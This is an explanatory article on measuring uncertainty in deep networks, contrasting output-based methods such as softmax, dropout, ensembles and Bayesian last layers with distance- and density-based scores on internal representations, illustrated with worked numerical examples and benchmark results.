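# Uncertainty in the Internal Representations of Deep Networks

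## Representations, outputs and kinds of uncertainty

A deep network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. The network computes in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer gives the output, such as a label for an image or the next word of a text. The numbers at a layer in between form the network's internal representation of the input. Representation uncertainty is doubt about whether that representation describes a particular image or sentence well enough to trust anything computed from it.

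Most methods for measuring uncertainty in deep networks use the network's output rather than its internal representations. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the typical method as producing a distribution over predictions, which a measure then summarises as a number.

### From an image to a probability

We can write a network as g(h(x)), where x is the input. The encoder, h, turns the input into the representation h(x), a vector whose coordinates are its features. The head, g, turns the representation into an output. We can split the network at any layer, though for image classifiers researchers usually split it just before the last layer.

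In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify photographs as cats, airplanes or trucks. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard labelled dataset. Each has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input x is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network's encoder, a ResNet-18, normally reduces this list to 512 features. For each class, the head computes a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant, which gives three scores, or logits. A language model also has an encoder and a head, but its head computes a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

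A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose a photograph gets a score of 4 for cat, 1 for airplane and 0 for truck. The powers are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The highest probability, here 0.936, is the most common form of output confidence.

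This calculation does not use the training data. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, so adding 100 to all three leaves every probability unchanged. The three probabilities must also sum to 1, with nothing set aside for "none of these". A photograph of a dog can therefore get the same scores of 4, 1 and 0 if the features that separate cats from vehicles also respond to dogs. Li and colleagues describe a cat–dog classifier that confidently labels an airplane as one or the other.

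Distance from the training data can even raise the confidence. If the representation doubles in length without changing direction, the scores also double, ignoring the head's bias terms. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 then become 8, 2 and 0, which raises the top probability from 0.94 to 0.997. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, warned against reading softmax outputs as a model's confidence for a similar reason. Confident errors also occur on ordinary inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two ordinary test images that a strong classifier mislabelled as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with probabilities of 83% and 88%.

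### Chance and ignorance

A probability of one half can come from two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more examples of the same kind do not remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin toss, where even the best model can only give probabilities because the outcome is random. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information could in principle reduce it. Their example is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is as unsure about this as about the coin toss, but could find the answer in a dictionary.

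The difference matters when the system can choose what to do next. If it must answer at once, a probability of one half leads to the same decision whichever kind of uncertainty produced it. If it can wait or ask for more training data, it is useful to know whether more data would help.

### Several predictions for one input

A single set of weights gives a single prediction for each input, and that prediction alone cannot show how much it depended on chance during training. Three standard methods address this by producing several predictions for the same input and measuring how much they vary.

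The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data, and updates it on the training data D. The result is the posterior, p(w | D), which gives more probability to weights that fit the data well. The prediction is then an average over all possible weights:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Suppose only three settings of the weights were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The averaged prediction would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65, and the spread from 0.1 to 0.9 would show how much the prediction depends on which setting is right. With more data, the posterior narrows and the spread shrinks. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network, so all practical methods approximate it.

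Monte Carlo dropout is a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty that takes little compute. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training. The user runs the same input through the network many times, with different units missing each time, then averages the outputs and records their spread. In one test, they gave a digit classifier an image of a 1, rotated step by step through twelve positions. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 to 7. For the two images labelled 5, the spread over 100 passes was extremely large, even though a single pass could give a probability close to 100%. Gillis and Trappenberg argue that the networks with missing units all stay close to one solution, so the method tends to understate epistemic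 uncertainty, particularly far from the training data.

A deep ensemble is an even simpler method, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five. All five train on the same data, but they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order, which was enough to make them differ usefully. In one of the paper's experiments, ensembles trained on handwritten digits were shown letters. Their averaged predictions became less certain as the ensemble grew, and much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles have become the standard of comparison in the field. Training and running five networks takes five times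 as much computation as one.

The usual way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to compare the entropies of several predictions. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With two outcomes, it is 0 bits if one is certain and 1 bit if both are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction counts as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions counts as the aleatoric part, and the difference counts as the epistemic part. Suppose two networks must choose between "cat" and "dog". If both give "cat" a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic, because each network is certain and they contradict each other.

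Researchers disagree about whether this division holds up. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that, as in the second case above, has narrowed the possibilities to two opposite models. Its epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum under the method above, but close to a minimum under a rival definition that counts the remaining models. A third definition is based on how much training data lies near the input, and the example does not give enough information to apply it. The paper also cites experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so in practice they carried nearly the same information.

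Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard measure conflicts with the standard definition. In Young's example, every training label is a fair coin flip, while the label to be predicted depends on a hidden fact that has no effect on the training data. The measure classes all the uncertainty about that label as epistemic, but no amount of further training data reduces it, although a single observation that reveals the hidden fact would remove it completely. Whether the coin flips themselves are aleatoric is also debatable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's exact physical state could predict the toss better than chance. "Aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful as rough names for sources of uncertainty, but an exact split between them depends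 on the model and the definition chosen.

### Checking an uncertainty score

Researchers check uncertainty scores in several ways, and a score can do well on one check and badly on another. Suppose a classifier labels eight images as follows.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

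A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct. Here the four most confident predictions average 0.96, but only three of them are correct. The other four average 0.625, and two of them are correct. The classifier is overconfident by 0.21 in the first group and 0.125 in the second, an average gap of about 0.17. Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed, 2026) compared two networks on small pictures of clothing and found that the more accurate one was also more overconfident.

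AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the errors are the positive cases, and lower confidence means a higher score. The three errors and five correct answers form 15 pairs, and the error has the lower confidence in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/15, or 0.73. Halving every confidence would make the classifier badly calibrated but would not change the AUROC, because the ranking would stay the same. A classifier with the same answers and a confidence of 0.625 on every image would be perfectly calibrated on this set, since 5/8 is 0.625, but its confidence would not help to find the errors.

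In selective prediction, the system answers only when its uncertainty score is low enough and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the case to a person. If the classifier answers all eight images, it gets 37.5% of them wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is above 0.9, it answers half the images and gets 25% of those wrong. Above 0.96, it answers a quarter of the images and makes no errors. Selective prediction works only if confident errors are rare. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mixed letters in with the digits, Monte Carlo dropout had low accuracy even at high confidence thresholds, while the ensembles were much more accurate.

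### Wrong, unfamiliar or badly represented

None of these checks settles what an uncertainty score should detect. Three candidates are easy to confuse: whether the output is probably wrong, whether the input is unfamiliar, and whether the representation is a sound basis for any prediction, regardless of which head uses it.

An input is in-distribution, or familiar, if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, if it comes from a different one. The label of a familiar input can still be in doubt. Li and colleagues studied images that show objects of more than one class, taken from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were unusually uncertain about these images, as they should be, even though the images came from the collection used for training. Scores based on the output separated them from truly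 OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Classifiers can also be confident about OOD inputs. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of in-distribution images as familiar, more than 60% of OOD images were also accepted, averaged over 14 models and several output-based scores.

Whether a representation is reliable is a separate question from whether the output is correct or the input is familiar. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (Park, Julistiono and colleagues, 2023) explicitly distinguishes reliability from OOD detection, and counts a representation as reliable if predictions for the various tasks built on it tend to be correct for that input. When the cat, airplane and truck network is shown an ordinary cat, the input is familiar and the output, "cat", is correct. But training did not require the encoder to keep the details that distinguish one breed from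 another, so a new head for naming breeds might well fail on the same representation. When the network is shown a dog, the input is unfamiliar and the three-class output is bound to be wrong. Yet an encoder trained on a broad range of images could place the dog near other dogs, where a suitable head would label it correctly.

More labelled data for the task can correct an error when the fault is in the head, but Park and colleagues note that it may not help when the representation itself is unreliable.

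## Why output-level methods take the representation as given

The standard uncertainty methods differ in how much of the network they treat as uncertain. Temperature scaling adjusts only the final scores. Bayesian last layers put a distribution over the head's weights. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles vary the encoder's weights too, but users normally look only at how much the outputs vary. None of these methods, as normally used, measures uncertainty in the representation h(x) itself. *Beyond Predictive Uncertainty* (Yang, 2026) describes the usual practice as treating learned representations as reliable by default.

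### Adjusting the scores or the head

Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. The user picks the constant that gives the best probabilities on labelled examples kept out of training. At a temperature of 2, the scores of 4, 1 and 0 for cat, airplane and truck become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.94 to 0.74. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Gillis and Trappenberg call the method a strong baseline that takes almost no extra work, but warn that a calibrated network can still be confidently wrong when the inputs change. The adjustment uses only the scores, so an image of a dog that scores 4, 1 and 0 also gets a 0.74 probability of "cat".

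A Bayesian last layer keeps the encoder fixed and puts a posterior on the head's weights. The result is a Bayesian linear model on top of a neural network's features, which is why researchers also call it a neural linear model. Suppose the weights w for one score have mean m and covariance matrix S. Ignoring the constant that the head adds, the score is the weighted sum h(x)ᵀw. Its mean is h(x)ᵀm and its variance is

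Var[h(x)ᵀw] = h(x)ᵀ S h(x)

*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) describes last-layer Laplace, a way to get S from a trained network. The Laplace method treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian there. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The last-layer version does this only for the head and keeps all earlier layers at their trained values. If changing a weight raises the loss steeply, few other values fit the data well, so the weight's variance is small. For example, if a head has two weights with second derivatives of 100 and 25 and no interaction between them, S = diag(0.01, 0.04).

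The score of an input with the representation (2, 1) then has a variance of 2² × 0.01 + 1² × 0.04 = 0.08, or a standard deviation of about 0.28. If the mean weights are 1.5 and 1, the mean score is 4.

This variance does depend on the training data. In Bayesian linear regression with a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1 for each weight and uncorrelated features, the second derivative for a weight is 1 plus the sum of the squares of its feature over the training examples. Sums of 99 and 24 would produce the S above. A third feature that was zero for every training example would leave its weight with the prior variance of 1, so an input with the representation (2, 1, 1) would get a variance of 1.08. A Bayesian last layer can flag an unfamiliar input if the encoder gives it unfamiliar features.

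Variational last layers learn the posterior during training and compute the variance without sampling, but the posterior covers only the weights of that layer. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) points out that a classifier built this way can express uncertainty only around decision boundaries that are linear in the learned features.

### When two inputs share a representation

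Suppose the encoder maps a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog to the same representation, (2, 1). Both get a score of 4 and a variance of 0.08, even if every training photograph with that representation showed a cat. A better choice of S would not help, because if h(x) = h(x′), then u(h(x)) = u(h(x′)) for any function u, so no score computed from the representation can separate the two inputs. This applies to softmax, temperature scaling, any posterior over the head's weights, and several heads on one encoder. Training the head on more cats would make matters worse, because it would shrink S and so lower the reported uncertainty about the dog as well as the cat.

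Inputs with nearly identical representations also get nearly identical standard deviations. The standard deviations of two inputs differ by at most the distance between their representations times the square root of the largest eigenvalue of S. In the example, that eigenvalue is 0.04 and its square root is 0.2, so two inputs whose representations are 0.1 apart have standard deviations within 0.02 of each other.

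The argument applies only to the layer from which a method takes its input. An earlier layer may still separate the cat from the dog, just as a language model's hidden states may hold information that its token probabilities lack. Merging inputs is also sometimes right, since a good cat classifier should give similar representations to the same cat in different light. It is harmful when the encoder merges clearly different inputs, often familiar and unfamiliar ones. Researchers call this feature collapse.

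### Representations that move with the posterior

The variance h(x)ᵀ S h(x) can fall because S shrinks or because h(x) changes. The usual explanation of why uncertainty falls with more data is that S shrinks. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in networks that predict molecular properties. The encoder was a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as atoms linked by bonds. It produced 64 features, which a Bayesian output layer turned into a prediction. The main dataset gives partition coefficients, which describe how a compound divides between octanol and water. When the share of the training data used grew from 1% to 20%, the average standard deviation of the output layer's weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the uncertainty of the predictions fell. Five other molecular datasets showed the same trends.

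The posterior in this study treats the weights as independent, so the variance of a prediction is roughly the sum of hᵢ²σᵢ² over the features, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i. With more data, the representations shifted towards features whose weights had low variance, which Choi and colleagues call latent-posterior alignment. In the two-feature example, the weights have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and the prediction for the input at (2, 1) has a variance of 0.08. Suppose further training raises the second standard deviation to 0.3 but moves the input to (2, 0.2). The average standard deviation then rises from 0.15 to 0.20, but the variance of the prediction falls to about 0.044.

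Choi and colleagues do not establish why the posterior widens. One plausible reason is that the training objective penalizes moving away from a prior with a standard deviation of 1. A weight whose feature is close to zero has little effect on predictions, so the penalty can pull it back towards the prior without making them much worse.

To test whether alignment affects uncertainty, the researchers added penalties that discouraged alignment. The predictions became less accurate and more uncertain. However, the penalties also changed the length and sparsity of the representations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of alignment, as the researchers acknowledge. When they instead rewarded alignment during training, predictive uncertainty fell, while the average error, the calibration and the width of the weight posterior barely changed.

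A low variance from such a network is therefore hard to interpret. It may mean that the data constrain the weights tightly, or that the encoder has learned to rely on features for which the head's weights are fairly certain. The second reason may be sound for familiar molecules, but the encoder is deterministic, so the formula does not account for uncertainty about where it has placed a new molecule. It is somewhat reassuring that the most uncertain 5% of test molecules had unusually long representations and lay near the edges of the data, and that rewarding alignment strengthened the link between uncertainty and sparse regions of the representation space. However, the test molecules came from the same datasets as the training molecules, so the study does not show what happens with new families of chemicals.

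### Methods that vary every weight

The argument from identical representations does not apply in the same way to Monte Carlo dropout, full-network posteriors and deep ensembles. Each random draw or ensemble member k has its own encoder hₖ and its own head gₖ, so two inputs with the same representation in one encoder may have different representations in another. But the usual measure of uncertainty is the spread of the outputs gₖ(hₖ(x)). In a regression ensemble, for example, the epistemic part is the variance of the members' mean predictions.

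We can see what this spread includes by changing all the weights of one network slightly. For a linear head,

change in score ≈ h(x)ᵀδw + wᵀδh

where δw is the change in the head's weights and δh is the change in the representation that results from changing the encoder's weights. A Bayesian last layer measures the first term. The second term brings in the encoder, but only after multiplication by the head's weights. If w is (1.5, 1) and the features change by (0.2, −0.3), the score changes by 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. A different head, with weights (1.5, −1), would turn the same change in the features into a change of 0.6 in the score.

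A large representation can change in many ways without affecting the output. The cat, airplane and truck classifier has 512 features, but only two independent directions in the representation space affect the differences between its three scores. The features can move in the other 510 directions without changing any probability.

Representations are also hard to compare across an ensemble, because separately trained networks do not share a coordinate system. One network may have a feature value of 2 with a weight of 3, and another a feature value of 3 with a weight of 2. Both give a score of 6, and the features may differ only in scale. This is a good practical reason to compare outputs instead, since they refer to the same classes in every member.

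### Partly random networks

If uncertainty about the encoder matters for predictions, a network with a posterior on every layer should predict better than one with a posterior on only some layers. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) tested this with four approximate methods on eight datasets and found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. On CIFAR-10, a Laplace posterior over only the first and last layers did slightly better than one over the whole network, with 900 times fewer random weights.

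These results do not show that the last layer alone is enough. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, Sharma and colleagues measured each network's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the network gives the correct class a higher probability. An ordinary network scored 0.862, one with a random last layer 0.933 and a fully random one 0.944. The best score, 0.834, came from a network with randomness in both the last layer and the block of layers before it, so its features varied too.

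Fully random networks may also do badly because the approximations to their posteriors are poor. Sharma and colleagues re-examined posterior samples that another group had produced with 512 specialised processors. Three runs of the sampler all gave the same prediction for 90% of ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% of images with some types of corruption. If each run had explored the posterior well, their predictions should have matched much more often. An exact posterior over the whole network might therefore do better than the approximations researchers can compute today.

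The position of the random weights can matter more than their number. With a fixed representation, Gaussian weights in the head can only give a numerical output a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. Linhard and Filippone (2026), in *Sparsifying Stochasticity, Not Capacity*, tried several arrangements on a target with two peaks. They measured the error as how far probability would have to move, on average, to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. The error was 0.686 for a network with no randomness, 0.495 when the whole output layer was random, and 0.074 with a single random bias in the first layer. Making every weight random, with fixed prior widths, gave an error of 5.4.

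The two peaks were a property of the data, so this experiment tests whether a network can express aleatoric uncertainty and does not measure uncertainty about the features. On eight standard tabular datasets, where a simpler output distribution was enough, Linhard and Filippone found that networks with about half their weights random performed on par with fully random ones. Selecting by chance which weights would be random worked about as well as learning which to select.

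### The last layer against the whole network

Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*. They replaced each trained network with its linear approximation, as in the formula for the change in a score, and compared a posterior over the head's weights with a posterior over all the weights.

Their theoretical analysis compares how well the two versions fit the data when the network's weights are random initial ones, in the limit where layer width and the number of training examples grow in proportion. They measure fit by the probability that the model assigns to the data before seeing them. The full version had an advantage only when the examples greatly outnumbered the features. This is common in practice, since a ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features and ImageNet has 1.28 million training images.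 But when Wilson and colleagues trained small networks, the advantage disappeared and the last-layer version fit better.

Experiments on trained networks gave the same result. The full and last-layer versions performed about equally on nine regression datasets, and neither was consistently better on image classifiers up to the size of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The variance of its predictions separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84 for the full version and 0.82 for the last-layer version, a difference within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took about 16 minutes and 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with two and a half hours and 71 gigabytes for the full version.

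Wilson and colleagues suggest that epistemic uncertainty arises from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. Their experiments support the narrower claim that adding the encoder's weights to the posterior hardly improved the spread of the outputs as an uncertainty score. The comparison did not cover changes in the features that never reach the output. The posteriors with and without the encoder's weights also both stay close to a single trained solution, whereas an ensemble combines several. Deep ensembles performed best overall on the image tasks where the researchers had the resources to run them.

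By contrast, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that Bayesian last layers underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they leave out the earlier layers. They add an estimate of the missing part. With red wines as familiar inputs and white wines as unfamiliar ones, this raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs from 0.88 to 0.96. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for photographs of house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 for CIFAR-100. The correction also helped in a task where a program must explore to find a rare, high reward. In the hardest version, the program lost less than half as much reward as with a standard Bayesian last layer.

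Two details weaken this evidence that the encoder matters. First, a variational last layer, which has no posterior over the encoder either, reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the wines and came close to the corrected method on the exploration task. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting the last layer better. Second, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues estimate the earlier layers' contribution as a linear function of the last layer's features. The corrected variance still has the form h(x)ᵀ S′ h(x), with a different matrix S′ that never gives a lower variance than S. The cat and the dog at (2, 1) would get a higher variance than before, but still the same one.

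### When the output is enough

There is a good case for measuring uncertainty at the output when a system uses one head to make one kind of decision. Sharma and colleagues note that a Bayesian network exists to make predictions, so the distribution of its predictions is what ultimately matters. If the features move in one of the 510 directions that do not affect the three-class probabilities, the decision stays the same.

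Using only the last layer also takes far less memory and computation. A covariance matrix for 512 weights has about 262,000 entries, while one for all of the roughly 11 million weights in a ResNet-18 would have more than 100 trillion. Full-network methods therefore need further approximations.

How well this works depends on the task. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many uncertainty methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. An ordinary single network was highly competitive with much more elaborate methods in selective prediction, but deep ensembles were clearly better than the single network at detecting very unfamiliar images, such as close-ups of textures.

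Relying on the output is harder to justify when someone reuses the encoder with a new head, such as one for cat breeds. The new head may depend on some of the 510 directions that do not affect the old one, and the spread of the old head's outputs does not directly measure how reliable the features are in those directions. Even with the original head, a dog that the encoder has placed among the cats remains a problem.

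## Distance and density in representation space

The simplest uncertainty score based on representations is the distance between a new input's representation and those of the training data. It requires no change to the network. The user runs the training data through the encoder once and records the representations for comparison. Many unfamiliar inputs get unusual representations, which this score can detect, but it cannot detect a dog that the encoder has placed among the cats.

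Unlike output confidence, a distance or density score can flag an input that is unusual only in features that the head ignores. *CORE* (2026) calls these features a blind spot of all scores computed from the logits.

### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance is a poor guide because some features vary much more than others. Mahalanobis distance measures in units of the spread found in the training data. The usual procedure has four steps:

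1. Run each training example through the encoder and record its representation, z = h(x).
2. Average the representations of each class c to get the centre of the class, μ_c.
3. Subtract the centre of its class from each representation, and compute a single covariance matrix, Σ, from the differences in all classes.
4. Compute the squared distance from a new representation to every centre, and keep the smallest.

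The squared distance to class c is

d_c²(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose a class has its centre at (0, 0) and covariance Σ = diag(4, 1), so the standard deviation is 2 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The point (4, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4²/4 = 4, and the point (0, 3) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3²/1 = 9. The point (4, 0) is farther from the centre in Euclidean distance, but it is only two standard deviations away, while (0, 3) is three. If the features of this class follow a Gaussian distribution, about 14% of its members have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 4, and about 1% have one above 9.

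The variance of a Bayesian last layer, h(x)ᵀ S h(x), has a form similar to Mahalanobis distance. In the regression example, S is also the inverse of a matrix computed from the training representations. But the variance measures from the origin, while Mahalanobis distance measures from the nearest class.

### Relative distance, nearest neighbours and mixtures

Some features vary a lot without helping to tell the classes apart, and they add noise to the distance. Relative Mahalanobis distance reduces their influence. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training representations, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the squared distance under that Gaussian, d₀²(z), from the distance to each class:

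r_c(z) = d_c²(z) − d₀²(z)

The score is again the smallest value over the classes. Suppose there are three equally common classes with centres at (0, −6), (0, 0) and (0, 6), each with covariance diag(4, 1). Taken together, the representations have mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 25), because the class centres differ only in the second feature. The point (4, 0) then has a relative distance of 4 − 4 = 0, since it is unusual only in a feature that does not separate the classes. The point (0, 3), halfway between two centres, has a relative distance of 9 − 9/25 = 8.64.

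Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that the subtraction helped most with networks that were trained on other images and not trained further on ImageNet. For twelve networks that were trained further on ImageNet, the two versions did equally well on average.

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the new representation to the k-th closest training representation, often after scaling every representation to length 1. If the three closest lie at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 3, the score is 0.5 for k = 1 and 3 for k = 3. A larger k gives less weight to a single stray training example. The method does not assume that the classes have any particular shape, but it has to store and search the training representations, whereas Mahalanobis distance needs only the centres and one matrix.

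A Gaussian mixture describes the training representations as a sum of several Gaussians, which gives a density at every point. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, fitted one mixture per class and combined them:

p(z) = Σ_y p(z | y) p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of training examples that the network labels y. The score is the surprise, −log p(z), which is high where training representations are rare. For a single Gaussian, the surprise is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant. With covariance diag(4, 1), the surprise is about 4.5 at (4, 0) and 7.0 at (0, 3).

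The mixture also gives a probability for each class through Bayes' rule, p(y | z) = p(z | y) p(y) / p(z). Postels and colleagues use the entropy of these probabilities as the aleatoric uncertainty and the surprise as the epistemic uncertainty. In the three-class example, the point (0, 3) is equally close to two centres, so its entropy is 1 bit. The point (0, 12) has a squared distance of 36 from the nearest centre and 144 from the next, so its class is almost certain, but its surprise is much higher than that of (0, 3).

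### Which layer to measure

The score depends heavily on the layer. Each layer of an ordinary network can lose information about the input but cannot add any. Early layers therefore keep many details that the task does not need, and late layers keep fewer.

Postels and colleagues compared densities at early and late layers in a small network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of house numbers. They gradually rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees and added increasing noise to the test house numbers. Densities at early layers quickly showed that the changed images were unfamiliar. Densities at late layers responded more slowly, and behaved much like Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles as accuracy fell. Computing the densities required only one network and one pass per image.

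The best layer for detecting unfamiliar images depended on how they differed from the training images. A network trained on house numbers separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.99 at its first layer and 0.91 at its last. It separated them from house numbers rotated by 90 degrees with an AUROC of 0.62 at its first layer and 0.92 at its last. Postels and colleagues suggest that early layers detect local patterns, which rotating the whole image leaves largely unchanged.

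With the two datasets swapped, the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave an AUROC of 0.04 for house numbers, meaning that the house number was scored as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 photograph in 96% of pairs. The last layer reached 0.74, about the same as an ensemble of ten networks. These are early results from small networks, but they give a good reason to prefer late layers for estimating epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to detecting any change in the input.

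### The length of the representation

Mahalanobis distance works much better on some networks than on others with similar accuracy. Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why in *Mahalanobis++*. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the miss rate, the share of OOD images that also passed. SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, had a miss rate of 58% on NINCO, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes. Another network, with 84.5% accuracy, had a miss rate of only 31%.

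The method assumes that the representations of every class follow a Gaussian with the same covariance. For SwinV2-B, which has 1,024 features, this implies that representations within a class should have almost the same length, but their lengths varied widely, both within and between classes. Images with short representations got low distances whether they were familiar or not. Black or single-colour images, which should be easy to reject, often passed as familiar because they activate the network only weakly.

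For example, suppose class A has its centre at (10, 0) and class B at (0, 2), and the wide spread of class A raises the shared standard deviation to 2 for both features. An unfamiliar image with weak activations lands at (1.2, 1.2). Its squared distance from class B is (1.2² + 0.8²)/4 = 0.52, so the image counts as very familiar.

Müller and Hein's solution, Mahalanobis++, divides every representation by its length before computing the centres, the covariance and the distances. In the example, the two centres move to about (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the image moves to (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees from both. With SwinV2-B, the miss rate on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%. The original method failed 10 of 17 tests with synthetic images such as noise, and the new one passed them all. Over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for the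 highest softmax probability. Three networks did not improve, but in two of them the lengths had not been a problem.

Scaling to length 1 does not always work best. Janiak and colleagues divided each representation by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets. It was sometimes negative, and negative values make long representations even longer. A rule for choosing β from familiar data alone lowered the average miss rate only from 36.0% to 35.3%.

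### Near and far benchmarks

Researchers divide OOD images into near ones, which resemble the training classes, and far ones, which look clearly different. The table averages Müller and Hein's results for two networks over two near datasets (NINCO and SSB-hard) and three far ones (Textures, OpenImages-O and iNaturalist). The figures are miss rates, so lower is better. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit.

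| Score | Computed from | SwinV2-B, near | SwinV2-B, far | ConvNeXtV2-B, near | ConvNeXtV2-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | output | 56% | 35% | 51% | 27% |
| Energy | output | 43% | 30% | 39% | 19% |
| Nearest neighbour | representation | 70% | 20% | 50% | 19% |
| Mahalanobis | representation | 70% | 23% | 42% | 14% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | representation | 61% | 21% | 41% | 16% |
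| Mahalanobis++ | representation | 47% | 13% | 35% | 12% |

Mahalanobis++ was the best of these scores on far images with both networks. On near images, it was best with ConvNeXtV2-B, but the energy score was better with SwinV2-B. With SwinV2-B, the other distances did worse than the softmax probability on near images but clearly better on far ones. Even the best scores missed more than a third of the near OOD images.

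Distance scores do less well on older networks. For far images with a ResNet-50, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.74 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.85 for the softmax probability, 0.86 for relative Mahalanobis and 0.89 for energy. On individual datasets, Mahalanobis distance beat the softmax probability on textures (0.90 to 0.82) but lost on the plants and animals of iNaturalist (0.64 to 0.88). In the benchmarks run for *CORE*, scores computed from the representation also differed more in performance between convolutional networks, such as ResNets, and transformers than any other kind of score did.

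Near images are also hard to detect with output scores. In *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.88 for near images when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, but only 0.76 when ImageNet was. The energy score's AUROC was within 0.01 of the softmax probability's on all four datasets tested.

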